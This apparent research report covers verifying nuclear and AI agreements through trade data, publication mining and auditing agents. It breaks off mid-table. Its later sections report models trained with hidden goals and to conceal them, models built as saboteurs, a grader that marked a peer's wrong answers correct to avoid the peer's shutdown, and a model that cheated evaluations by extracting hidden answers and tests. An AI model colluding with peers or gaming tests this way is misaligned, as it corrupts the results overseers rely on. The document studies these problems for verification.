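A covert program may leave traces in trade records when the state buys materials and machines, years before there is a site for a satellite or power meter to monitor. Analysts compare these records with the state's declarations and look for purchases that the declared program does not explain. In customs work, where fraud is common, more than 90% of the shipments that software ranks as most suspicious can turn out to be fraudulent. Treaty violations are much rarer and the goods are harder to identify, so trade data mainly give inspectors reasons to ask questions.

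### The records

Traders declare goods to customs under the Harmonized System, which sorts all goods into about 5,000 groups. Each group has a six-digit code that most countries share, such as 2612.10 for uranium ore, and many countries add digits of their own.

Some customs data are available as records of single transactions. As Versino, Cojazzi and Contini explain in *Understanding nuclear trade*, these can include the company names, a description of the goods, and the quantity, value and date. Private firms sell these records, but only for some countries. Trade statistics cover many more countries, but they combine all transactions under a commodity code for a month or a year and omit company names. Shipping documents, such as cargo lists, can add the ports and the recipient.

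States with an Additional Protocol also report certain exports to the IAEA every quarter and state where the recipient intends to use the goods. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. The list of reportable goods is based on supplier guidelines from 1995 and leaves out most dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses.

Mead describes in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* how the agency's analysts check whether quantities, dates, names and addresses agree across sources. They monitor uranium and reactor parts regularly, and examine goods such as lasers and carbon fiber case by case. If something doesn't fit, the agency can question the state or send inspectors. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021) write in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* that even when everything fits, the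 analysis helps the agency estimate how quickly a state could produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which influences how often inspectors visit.

### Codes that cover too much

Centrifuge plants use pressure transducers to measure the pressure of uranium gas. Chemical plants and chip factories use them too, and their customs code, 9026.20, covers nearly every instrument that measures the pressure of a liquid or gas. Export-controlled transducers cost around $1,000 at the time, more than ordinary gauges and less than the most sophisticated instruments, so Versino and colleagues narrowed their search to monthly exports with an average price of $800 to $1,200.

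This filter works best on single transactions or small monthly totals. If a month's exports combined 10 transducers at $1,000 each with 990 gauges at $20 each, the average price would be about $30 and the filter would miss the transducers.

Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, estimate how likely it is that trade under a code is nuclear:

P(nuclear | code) = P(controlled | code) × P(nuclear | controlled).

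The first factor is the share of trade under the code that meets the specification on an export-control list. The second is the share of those controlled goods that goes to nuclear use. If the shares were 1% and 10%, 0.1% of the trade under the code would be for nuclear use. Experts estimated each factor only to an order of magnitude, so their product can be used to rank codes but not to calculate the odds of a violation.

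Only 17 groups of goods ranked high enough for the atlas. Uranium, reactors and fresh fuel ranked highest, while nickel powder and high-purity magnesium ranked low. A state that built a covert plant from dual-use goods would therefore leave most of its traces under the least informative codes.

### Mirror statistics

The exporting and importing countries usually report the same trade separately. Economists call the two sets of figures mirror statistics, and analysts can compare them:

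gap = exports that A reports sending to B − imports that B reports receiving from A.

A large gap could mean that importers in B hid the goods or that the goods went somewhere else. But many gaps have innocent causes. Import values normally include freight and insurance, so a $1 million export might be recorded as a $1.07 million import. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and the two customs offices may classify the same goods under different codes. When goods change ships on the way, A may record the intermediate port as their destination.

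Sometimes the data needed for a comparison are missing. According to Garcia-Vazquez in *Bridging the Global Trade Data Gap with Mirror Data*, countries report 15% of trade data late, erratically or not at all. Statisticians fill these gaps with the trading partner's figures, which gives a reasonable estimate of the trade but no independent check on it. The atlas has a similar limitation because it uses a database that reconciles the importer's and exporter's reports. This gives a cleaner overview but can remove the discrepancies a verifier would want to examine. Even the original reports would not reveal a sale that both governments kept out of their statistics.

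### Predicting what a declared program should import

Analysts can also ask whether a country buys more than its declared program needs. For uranium, the calculation resembles the IAEA's test for missing material:

unexplained surplus = imports + domestic production − exports − declared use − growth in declared stocks.

Suppose a country imports 260 tonnes of natural uranium, produces and exports none, and declares that it used 200 tonnes and added 40 to its stocks, which leaves a surplus of 20 tonnes. If the combined error of these figures has a standard deviation of 15 tonnes, the surplus is only 1.3 standard deviations, below the IAEA's usual alarm thresholds of two or three. Yet it is twice the 10 tonnes that the agency treats as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for one bomb. If the state secretly mined its own ore instead, the material would never cross a border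 and this calculation would show no surplus.

Dual-use goods are harder because states do not declare how much of them they need. One rough guide, which the atlas uses for its 17 groups of goods, is revealed comparative advantage (RCA). For imports, it is

RCA = good's share of the country's imports / good's share of world imports.

An RCA of 3 means the good takes up three times its usual share. A large wind-turbine industry could explain such a high value for carbon fiber. A better model would predict imports from the size of each industry, but purchases for a covert plant could still be too small to distinguish from prediction error.

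*Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* (Lee, Lim and Yim, 2026) uses trade data and machine learning to assess the proliferation risk of nuclear power development. Such an assessment could help an inspectorate choose which countries to examine, but a high risk score is not evidence of an illegal purchase.

### Matching names and tracing owners

Transaction records can show who bought the goods, but one company may appear under a Persian or Russian name, several English spellings and an abbreviation. Matching software typically converts the names to one alphabet, removes words such as "Limited" and scores how similar the results are. It then compares addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers. A standard method gives each detail on which two records agree the weight

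w = log₂(m / u),

where m is how often two records of the same company agree on that detail, and u is how often records of different companies do. If m is 80% and u is 0.01% for a phone number, a match adds about 13 points. For a common word such as "Trading", with m at 80% and u at 20%, it adds only 2.

Even a small error rate can produce many false matches when the number of comparisons is large. Comparing 1,000 suspect companies with a million traders takes a billion comparisons, so an error rate of one in a million would still produce about 1,000 false matches.

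To find intermediaries, software links companies that share directors, shareholders or addresses, then follows the links outward from a known buyer. Some of these links mean little, because an agent who registers companies may give thousands of unrelated businesses the same address. And a new front company with a hired director may have no visible link to the real buyer.

C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes a pilot project that applied machine learning to company-level trade data. C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks, ran the project with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). According to NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*, analysts identified previously unknown companies that posed a proliferation risk from millions of transactions. This is good evidence that the method produces leads. Assessing how reliably it detects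 illicit trade would also require knowing how many leads were wrong and how many illicit buyers it missed, and the number of missed buyers is nearly impossible to establish.

### What customs-fraud models catch

Customs offices have better figures because they can inspect shipments. In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) tested a model on 1.9 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria inspected nearly every shipment, so the team knew which declarations were false. Most fraudulent declarations understated the value or gave a wrong code or country of origin. The data did not include goods that smugglers never declared.

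DATE first builds 100 small decision trees, whose rules combine details such as weight, price and tax. It then weights the rules according to the importer and the type of goods. Finally, it estimates the chance of fraud and the extra tax that an inspection would bring in. The team tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent:

| Share of shipments inspected | Inspections that found fraud | Share of all fraud found | Share of extra tax found |
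|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

These results are for shipments ranked by the chance of fraud. Ranking them by expected tax raised the share of tax found to 49.3% when 1% of shipments were inspected, but only 82.3% of those inspections found fraud. The paper's abstract combines the better figure from each ranking.

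The data were also flawed because, for fraudulent shipments, they contained officers' corrected values instead of the values importers had declared. The team reduced these values by about 40% to imitate the original declarations, and the results held up fairly well. But cutting value and tax by the same percentage leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so the model could still have benefited from the corrections.

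DATE would do much worse if violations were as rare as in the opening section's example. When 1% of declarations were inspected, the model flagged about 0.075% of honest ones. With the same error rates and only 5 violations per 10,000 declarations, 22% of its alarms would be real, instead of 93%.

Among new importers absent from the training data, DATE still found about 90% of the fraud when customs inspected 5% of their shipments. That is encouraging for the search for front companies, but these importers were evading tax, which tends to leave odd prices in the records. A front company buying for a weapons program can pay the full price and all the tax, so its records may show no odd prices.

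Models trained on past cases can also fail when trade changes. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) simulated several years of customs work in three African countries. They reduced inspections from 100% to 10% of shipments and retrained a model called DATE each week on what the inspections had found. In one country, DATE kept selecting shipments that resembled past fraud while trade patterns changed, and it ended up securing only 16% of the achievable extra tax. The figure rose to 57% when the team chose a tenth of the inspections at random. Random inspections made little difference in the other two countries.

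Random inspections would help a treaty verifier less than they help a customs agency. In the country where DATE failed, about 8% of imports were fraudulent, so 1,000 random inspections would find about 80 cases. If 5 in every 10,000 shipments violated a treaty, it would take an average of 2,000 random inspections to find one violation.

### Looking for smuggled AI chips

For an agreement on AI, Wasil and colleagues propose using customs data to look for imports of AI chips that far exceed the needs of a region's declared data centers. They cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, an American program whose officials check the buyers of defense equipment before granting a license and again after delivery. Chips would also need in-person checks like these, since a customs record can show that a chip entered a country but not where it is now.

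Transshipment makes it harder to account for chips. Suppose a trading hub imports 500,000 AI chips, reports re-exporting 100,000 and has 380,000 in its data centers. Smugglers may have taken the other 20,000 out of the country, but those chips could also be in warehouses, or inside servers that were exported under a different customs code. Even a 1% error in the import figure would be 5,000 chips, enough for one of the small hidden clusters discussed in the section on image recognition.

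Customs-fraud models might be more useful for chips than for nuclear goods. An AI chip is worth far more per kilogram than most computer parts, and a smuggler who declares it as a cheaper product commits the kind of fraud that DATE is designed to detect. But these models only work on shipments that someone declares.

The chip tracking proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would use cameras or location checks rather than customs data. Chips that a state makes in a secret factory would escape both methods.

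### Adding trade data to the search for covert sites

In the opening example, a detector flagged about 105 of 10,000 industrial sites. On average, 4.75 of these were covert facilities and about 100 were innocent. Suppose analysts then check each flagged site against trade data, which confirm 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. If the two sources make independent errors, this leaves about 3.8 real alarms and 5 false ones. In general,

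real alarms / false alarms after the check = real alarms / false alarms before it × (0.80 / 0.05).

The check multiplies the ratio of real to false alarms by 16, which raises the share of alarms that are real from less than 5% to 43%. A third independent source of the same quality would raise it to 92%, but only about 3 of the 5 covert sites would still be on the list. Analysts could instead keep every site that either the detector or the trade data flagged. They would then expect to find 99% of the covert sites, along with about 600 false alarms.

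The gain shrinks quickly if the sources share errors. Imagine that 40 of the 100 innocent sites are chemical plants and chip factories, whose heavy cooling misled the image detector. They also buy pumps and pressure gauges that an enrichment plant would need, so the trade data wrongly confirm half of them instead of 5%. That leaves 23 false alarms, 20 from these plants and 3 from the other 60 sites. The results for other numbers of such plants are:

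| Innocent flagged sites with suspicious purchases | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 5 | 43% |
| 20 of 100 | 14 | 21% |
| 40 of 100 | 23 | 14% |
| 80 of 100 | 41 | 8% |

A test on randomly chosen factories would hardly reveal the problem, because forty unusual plants among 9,995 ordinary sites would raise the trade check's average false-alarm rate only from 5% to 5.2%. Developers would have to measure that check's false-alarm rate on sites that the image detector had already flagged.

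Two sources can also depend on the same document. If the customs record and the government's export report to the IAEA both rely on a company's invoice, a forged invoice will make both wrong in the same way. Two sources can also both miss the same activity, because a state that takes care to disguise a building will probably buy its equipment through intermediaries too.

The example assumes that analysts can link purchases to particular sites. They cannot do this with national statistics, since an unexplained surplus of pumps would make all 105 sites equally suspicious. Transaction records with delivery addresses are better, although the address may belong to a front company's office. Procurement notices and tenders sometimes name the facility that will use the goods.

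## Text-mining studies of publications, hiring and procurement

Scientists who join a secret program may stop publishing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed such a gap in the scientific literature and inferred that other countries were working on an atomic bomb. Software can now search millions of papers for similar changes. The AI models for nuclear literature that have published test scores classify and forecast open publications fairly well, but their developers did not test them on a hidden program. Research groups also stop publishing for many harmless reasons.

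### What Flyorov could infer

Flyorov had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940 and wanted to keep up with the field. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he searched foreign journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans, the British and the Americans must be working on a bomb. The Nuclear Museum also lists a letter from him to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb program. The authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, by which time intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

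*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, confirms that physicists deliberately held back papers. One group tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions as early as spring 1939 because its members foresaw nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, began only in 1942. The silence therefore started as a precaution, before there was a large program to hide, which makes it harder to infer such a program from missing papers.

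Flyorov was also less right about Germany, where physicists studied uranium but never had a bomb program on the American scale. The lack of published research in journals looked the same in both cases.

Published papers had already alerted other Soviet scientists. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) urged the government to organize military research on atomic energy, citing recent papers, mostly from abroad. A historian quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says the Smyth Report, the official American account of the bomb project, hinted "by omission" at methods that probably would not work.

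### Sorting papers by subject

The simplest text-mining method assigns each document to a subject or to a stage of a program, as the IAEA's prototype for sorting open sources does. In *NukeLM*, Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) describe an early language model for similar work. They further trained a general model on about 1.5 million abstracts from a US Department of Energy database by hiding 15% of the words or word parts and having the model predict them. Before this training, a smaller version of the model filled in "metal" after "heavy" in a sentence about heavy water reactors. Afterwards, it gave "water" a probability of 95.5%.

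The team then trained the model on 198,564 labeled abstracts, of which 23,268 concerned the nuclear fuel cycle. In the test, NukeLM had 82.7% precision and 80.4% recall. The same general model without the extra nuclear training had 80.0% precision and 77.2% recall, so the gain was modest.

If the test set had the same mix of subjects, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.2%. In a collection where one document in a thousand concerned the fuel cycle, about 3.5% of the flagged documents would be relevant. An analyst might still find the flags useful for sorting documents.

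The labels are a bigger limitation. They came from the database's subject categories, nine of which the team counted as related to the fuel cycle, including nuclear physics and radiation chemistry. NukeLM can therefore recognize nuclear research, but it did not learn to distinguish a weapons program from a power program. A model's source material also matters. Jain, Meenachi and Venkatraman (2020) built an earlier model, *NukeBERT*, from eight million words of nuclear papers and theses. Burke and colleagues point out that these came from one Indian research center and mostly concerned fast breeder reactors.

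### Forecasting who will work with whom

A second method, used in *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues, 2023), represents scientists, institutions and research topics as points in a network. Dated links connect scientists to their co-authors, institutions and topics. A model trained on past links forecasts new ones.

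For the nuclear papers, the team trained its models on 2015 to 2018 and tested them on 2020 and 2021. In each test, the model ranked the correct answer among 200 randomly chosen wrong ones. The score is the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = average of (1 / rank of the correct answer).

A model that always ranked the correct answer first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. Random guessing would score about 0.03.

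| Forecast | Nuclear papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Institution | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Research topic | 0.22 | 0.53 |

These scores were 30% to 80% better than those of models that ignored the order of events, and they varied with the data and the direction of the question. On one set of nuclear papers, a model scored 0.89 at predicting which topic a scientist would publish on next.

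A real search would be harder. One of the nuclear datasets had about 6,700 authors, so a co-author who ranked second among 201 candidates might rank about 35th among all of them. The team had also removed authors with fewer than 20 papers from this dataset, which would exclude many young recruits to a secret program. In the nuclear data, 99% of collaborations were between established authors, and most repeated earlier ones. The models therefore predicted well partly because scientists tend to keep working with the same colleagues.

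An analyst could use such a forecast as a baseline and look for scientists who depart from it. But the team tested whether predicted links appeared, not whether a missing link meant someone had joined a secret project.

### What newer language models add

Retrieval-augmented generation is one way around the limits of keyword search. Software finds the passages closest in meaning to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Analysts can add new documents without retraining the model. Parada and colleagues also report interest at the IAEA in measuring similarity between papers, which could reveal new research or matching work in two collaborating states.

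Text mining is much better at finding papers than at showing that none exist. The IAEA's 2025 workshop report warns that a retrieval system may give a wrong answer when it should indicate that it has no answer. If the system finds no recent work on a topic, an analyst still has to check whether no papers were published, the database lacks them, or the search missed them.

Language models can also do smaller jobs. Shahi and Hummel, in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, studied whether the models could sort scientific papers by field. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* evaluated whether they could identify places mentioned in open sources. Because many places share a name, the Argonne team also checked the results against geographic databases and had people review them. Reliable locations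 would help analysts decide where to point a satellite.

### How surprising a silence is

Suppose a research group has published an average of six papers a year. If the papers appeared independently of each other, the chance of none in a given year would be

P(no papers) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.25%.

This is striking for one group, but about 25 of 10,000 such groups would publish nothing in a given year by chance. The real number would be higher, because papers come in clusters and groups lose funding or break up.

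It is stronger evidence when many specialists stop publishing in the same year. If each of 30 specialists had a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least half would stop that year is about 1 in 28 million. They almost certainly stopped for a common reason, but it could be a closed institute, a canceled grant or a new company policy.

A group that stops publishing is strong evidence of a covert program only if ordinary groups rarely stop. If 80% of covert groups and 5% of ordinary ones stopped, the same rates as in the trade-data example, a stop would multiply the odds of a covert program by 16. If 40% of ordinary groups stopped, it would only double the odds.

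Commercial secrecy has made AI research less open. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges companies to publish more about how far they have automated their own research, so that outside experts can study the trend.

A ban on AI research would make it even less informative when a researcher stops publishing, because those who obeyed the ban would stop too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects a ban to reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If that is right, most researchers who stopped publishing would be complying with the ban.

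Changes in a database can also look like changes in research. Bales (2025) reports that INIS, the IAEA's database of nuclear literature, added 17,733 records in one week of 2025 with the help of AI-assisted scripts. Even in its exceptional weeks in 2014 and 2015, it had added at most 6,752. Anyone counting new records would have seen a surge in nuclear research that had not happened, and a backlog could make research seem to have slowed or stopped when it had not.

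The Manhattan Project could provide a historical test, though a good result would be only one success. Many of the papers physicists had withheld, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in *Physical Review* in April 1946, according to APS News (2024). Developers could run a detector on the journals up to 1942 and see whether it flagged fission. They would also have to count the other subjects it flagged, since the war took scientists away from many kinds of research.

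### Job advertisements, staff moves and tenders

Early research on AI methods may require little equipment. Scher cites an analysis that found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known AI models took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip. He considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. Researchers may be easier to track, since he estimates that those relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

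Software could extract the employer, location and required skills from job advertisements and compare them with what the organization has declared. If an agricultural institute advertised for engineers who had trained models on thousands of chips, inspectors would have a good reason to ask why. Public tenders can show the size and delivery date of a cooling system. Affiliations on papers show when scientists change employers, as long as they keep publishing.

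A state can avoid most of this monitoring by recruiting privately, using an existing defense contractor and keeping its purchases out of public tenders. Job advertisements and tenders are therefore most likely to expose a project before it becomes secret, or later, through a careless subcontractor. Scher mentions hiring only as something that financial intelligence might detect, along with chip rentals. This suggestion has not been tested on a known secret program.

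Scher expects monitoring of public research to mainly catch people who do not hide their work, such as those who publish banned results for ideological reasons. For covert projects, his first priority is whistleblowers. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers could expose a project even if it were split among many small clusters.

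Automation could make staff records less useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a secret bomb program used to need. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of the work in AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A project that hires fewer people has fewer job advertisements to hide and fewer potential whistleblowers.

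### Whether a large program can hide all its traces

The best argument for text-mining is that a large program leaves traces in many places that no single office controls. A government can remove a scientist's profile, but the scientist's old papers remain in libraries and in other people's reference lists. If someone saved an earlier copy of the staff page, the deletion is also a clue. C4ADS makes a similar argument about nuclear smugglers, who leave traces in public data even when they use front companies and forged documents.

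The nuclear record offers some support. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the secret programs that early IAEA safeguards missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. This does not show that publications revealed them, and nuclear programs need large plants that can be found by other means. Scher notes that in AI research, only chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint.

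The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modeled covert AI projects, reports in *additional research for plan a* that its members had different intuitions about how visible such a project would be and remain substantially uncertain. Traces of a covert project may also become harder to recognize. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important.

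The argument is therefore convincing for a program that needs thousands of new staff and several construction sites, but much weaker for a small team within an already secret organization, whose members may never have published.

### The cost to scientists

When monitors search for people instead of buildings, false alarms implicate individuals. If 100 of 30,000 AI researchers worked on a covert project, a detector that finds 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag 90 participants and about 600 innocent people. Scher's possible measures include interviews, lie detectors and sting operations, so a false alarm could have serious consequences. He acknowledges that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but suggests that even weak signals could prompt further investigation.

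Horawalavithana and colleagues propose that analysts use their forecasts to "narrow down important scientists from a specific country". They also name individual scientists whose publications or collaborations their models predicted, but do not suggest that any of them worked on weapons. Some of the keywords they used to select nuclear papers were as broad as "civil engineer" and "hydrodynamic", so a researcher could enter the dataset without doing nuclear work.

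Errors would affect some nationalities more than others. One nuclear dataset contained more than five times as many scientists from China as from the United States, and collaborations involving China were the hardest to predict. If analysts treated every departure from the forecast as a warning sign, they would flag Chinese scientists more often because the model predicted their collaborations less accurately.

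Removing nationality from the data would not solve this, because language, institution and co-authors reveal much of the same information. Names cause further errors. Different Chinese names can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so software may attribute two people's papers to one person, whose record then looks suspicious. It may also split one person's work between two spellings, making it look as if one scientist had stopped publishing and another had started.

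Scientists may respond to monitoring by publishing less or avoiding foreign colleagues. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after critics argued that it had cast suspicion on researchers because of their ties to China. A system that monitors publications could have a similar effect. Scientists who published less to avoid attention would then look suspicious, because the system is designed to flag such declines. Analysts could limit the harm by monitoring institutes rather than individuals and naming a person only when other evidence supports the suspicion.

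## Experiments with AI agents that evaluate other AI models

Power readings, purchases and publications can point to an AI project, but they don't show what the finished model can do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors could tell banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by their neutron emissions. A model has no such outward sign, so someone has to run and test it. An evaluation agent is an AI system that plans, runs and grades these tests. In published experiments, researchers hid behavior in models, and agents working alone identified it between 13% and 58% of the time. In one trial, a person reading an agent's transcripts found two saboteurs that the agent had missed in its report.

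### The agent's task under a treaty

Suppose a treaty bans any model that can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than 24 hours. An evaluation agent would have four jobs:

1. Confirm that the model it is testing is the declared one.
2. Draw out the model's full ability.
3. Give the model tasks and grade the results.
4. Compare the results with the limit and report to the inspectorate.

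The agent has to confirm which model it is testing because developers have a reason to cheat. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could show evaluators one version and release another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a possible check in which the chip running the model computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights or the code, and signs it with a secret key. The inspectorate then compares the hash from the test with one from the data center that uses the model.

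To make the hash hard to fake, the model would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden and can attest which code ran on it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this method was mostly solved in principle, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. A matching hash also proves only that the two models are the same, so the state could still have a better model somewhere else.

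Getting the model to show its full ability is harder. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals instead of inability. Evaluators therefore need a version without safeguards, and they may have to give the model better tools or train it further on similar tasks. Even then, they can prove a violation more easily than compliance, because a model that completes a forbidden task clearly has the ability, while one that fails might have succeeded with a better evaluator.

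Agents are attractive for this work because developers often release new versions of their models, and each may need a new test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that human researchers may be unable to keep up. Anthropic also notes that people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, whereas many copies of an agent can start from the same point. Scher and Thiergart see a further advantage for treaties, because two states might jointly build an "evaluations bot" to run experiments on model weights that neither would entrust to the other's staff. Later sections cover how to keep the weights and tests secret and how to guard against a rigged bot.

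### Searching for hidden behavior

Researchers usually test an auditing agent by having one team train a model to have a hidden goal or habit. The agent then tries to find out what it is.

In 2025 Anthropic built three such agents. The first, an investigator, could chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. It was tested on a model that secretly tried to do whatever it believed the scoring software used in training would rate highly, even where that software was mistaken. A single agent discovered this goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Three of four human teams had earlier found the goal. The fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's weights or training data. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison,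 but there is no sign that the agent did better. The researchers had also used this test while developing the agent, so it could do worse on a new one.

Another agent wrote tests for a behavior specified by a researcher. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish a model with the behavior from one without it. This agent may be the most useful of the three to treaty inspectors, because a treaty specifies in advance what it forbids. The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and elicited 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

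*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and had been trained not to confess it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. In each run, it wrote about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then made ten guesses at the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

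The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. This tool had another model write many varied pieces of text, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. Doing so can expose things that a model hides when it answers as an assistant.

The result depended heavily on how the team had hidden the behavior. When the target had learned the behavior from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs. When the target had learned it from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the tool hardly helped. A state trying to deceive inspectors would choose the method that hides the behavior best, so the average success rate overstates how well the tool would work in treaty verification.

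*AuditBench* can't provide a false-alarm rate because every model in it had a hidden behavior. Even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses, so an inspectorate could use the guesses as leads but not as findings.

The runs were cheap, however. At the model's launch price of $5 per million output tokens, the investigator's writing cost about 13 cents per run, although reading the target's answers and running the target cost more. The study investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of over 11,000 investigations, more than a human team could realistically carry out.

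### A trial with honest models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor called Petri then generated about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 instructions. A researcher who does this work in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the output and identified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

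Petri almost always flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this information when it summarized and averaged thousands of them. Designs in which an agent releases only a verdict could have the same problem. The researcher corrected this audit by reading the worst transcripts, which a state with a secret model would not want to share.

The researcher accused neither of the two benign models, though both looked suspicious enough that a real auditor would have investigated further. Two benign models are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The sabotaging models were easier to catch than a state's model might be, because they had not been trained to hide what they did.

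Petri began as an open-source tool in 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a short seed instruction. An auditor model then acts out the situation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 instructions, with two auditor models and three judge models from different companies, to produce 1,086 scores for each tested model.

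Anthropic cautions that these scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which instructions the researchers included. A treaty limit needs an absolute value, so states basing one on such scores would have to agree on the instructions, the auditors and the judges as well as the limit itself, and renegotiate when any of these became outdated.

### Graders that favor their own family

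A program can't check some answers, so they need a grader's judgment. AI graders tend to favor their own answers and those of related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 graders on criteria that a program could also check, such as whether an answer contained commas. Graders could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if the answer was their own. In a coding test, GPT-5 was the most accurate grader overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. A grader can therefore score high on accuracy and still strongly favor one party's model.

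Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for bias between related models, using two American families, Llama and Gemma, and two Chinese ones, Qwen and Yi. The judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. It would be misleading simply to count how often a judge prefers its own family, since that family may give better answers. The team instead calculated

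lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges.

Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. In all four families, the judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Changing which families served as judges altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges, so the size of the bias varies with the models and the method.

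Two states could use a panel of graders that includes models from both sides. When Pombal and colleagues had models from five families vote, the bias shrank but did not disappear. The effect of the bias also depends on what is being tested. On a safety test, a lenient grader helps the state that owns the model, but under a limit on abilities, the same leniency makes the model look more capable and could produce a false accusation.

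A grader may also distort a score on purpose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested acted to protect other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro marked a peer's wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift the peer's score above the threshold for shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown. The researchers staged these situations, but a treaty that required states to delete banned models would create a real one. An inspectorate could withhold the limit and the consequences from the grader, though a capable grader might guess them.

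### One model on both sides of a limit

Even an unbiased grader needs rules, and the choice of rule can decide the verdict. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve that can be written as

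P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a strong model, the result depends largely on a few very long tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column below compares each result with the illustrative treaty limit of 24 hours.

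| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour limit |
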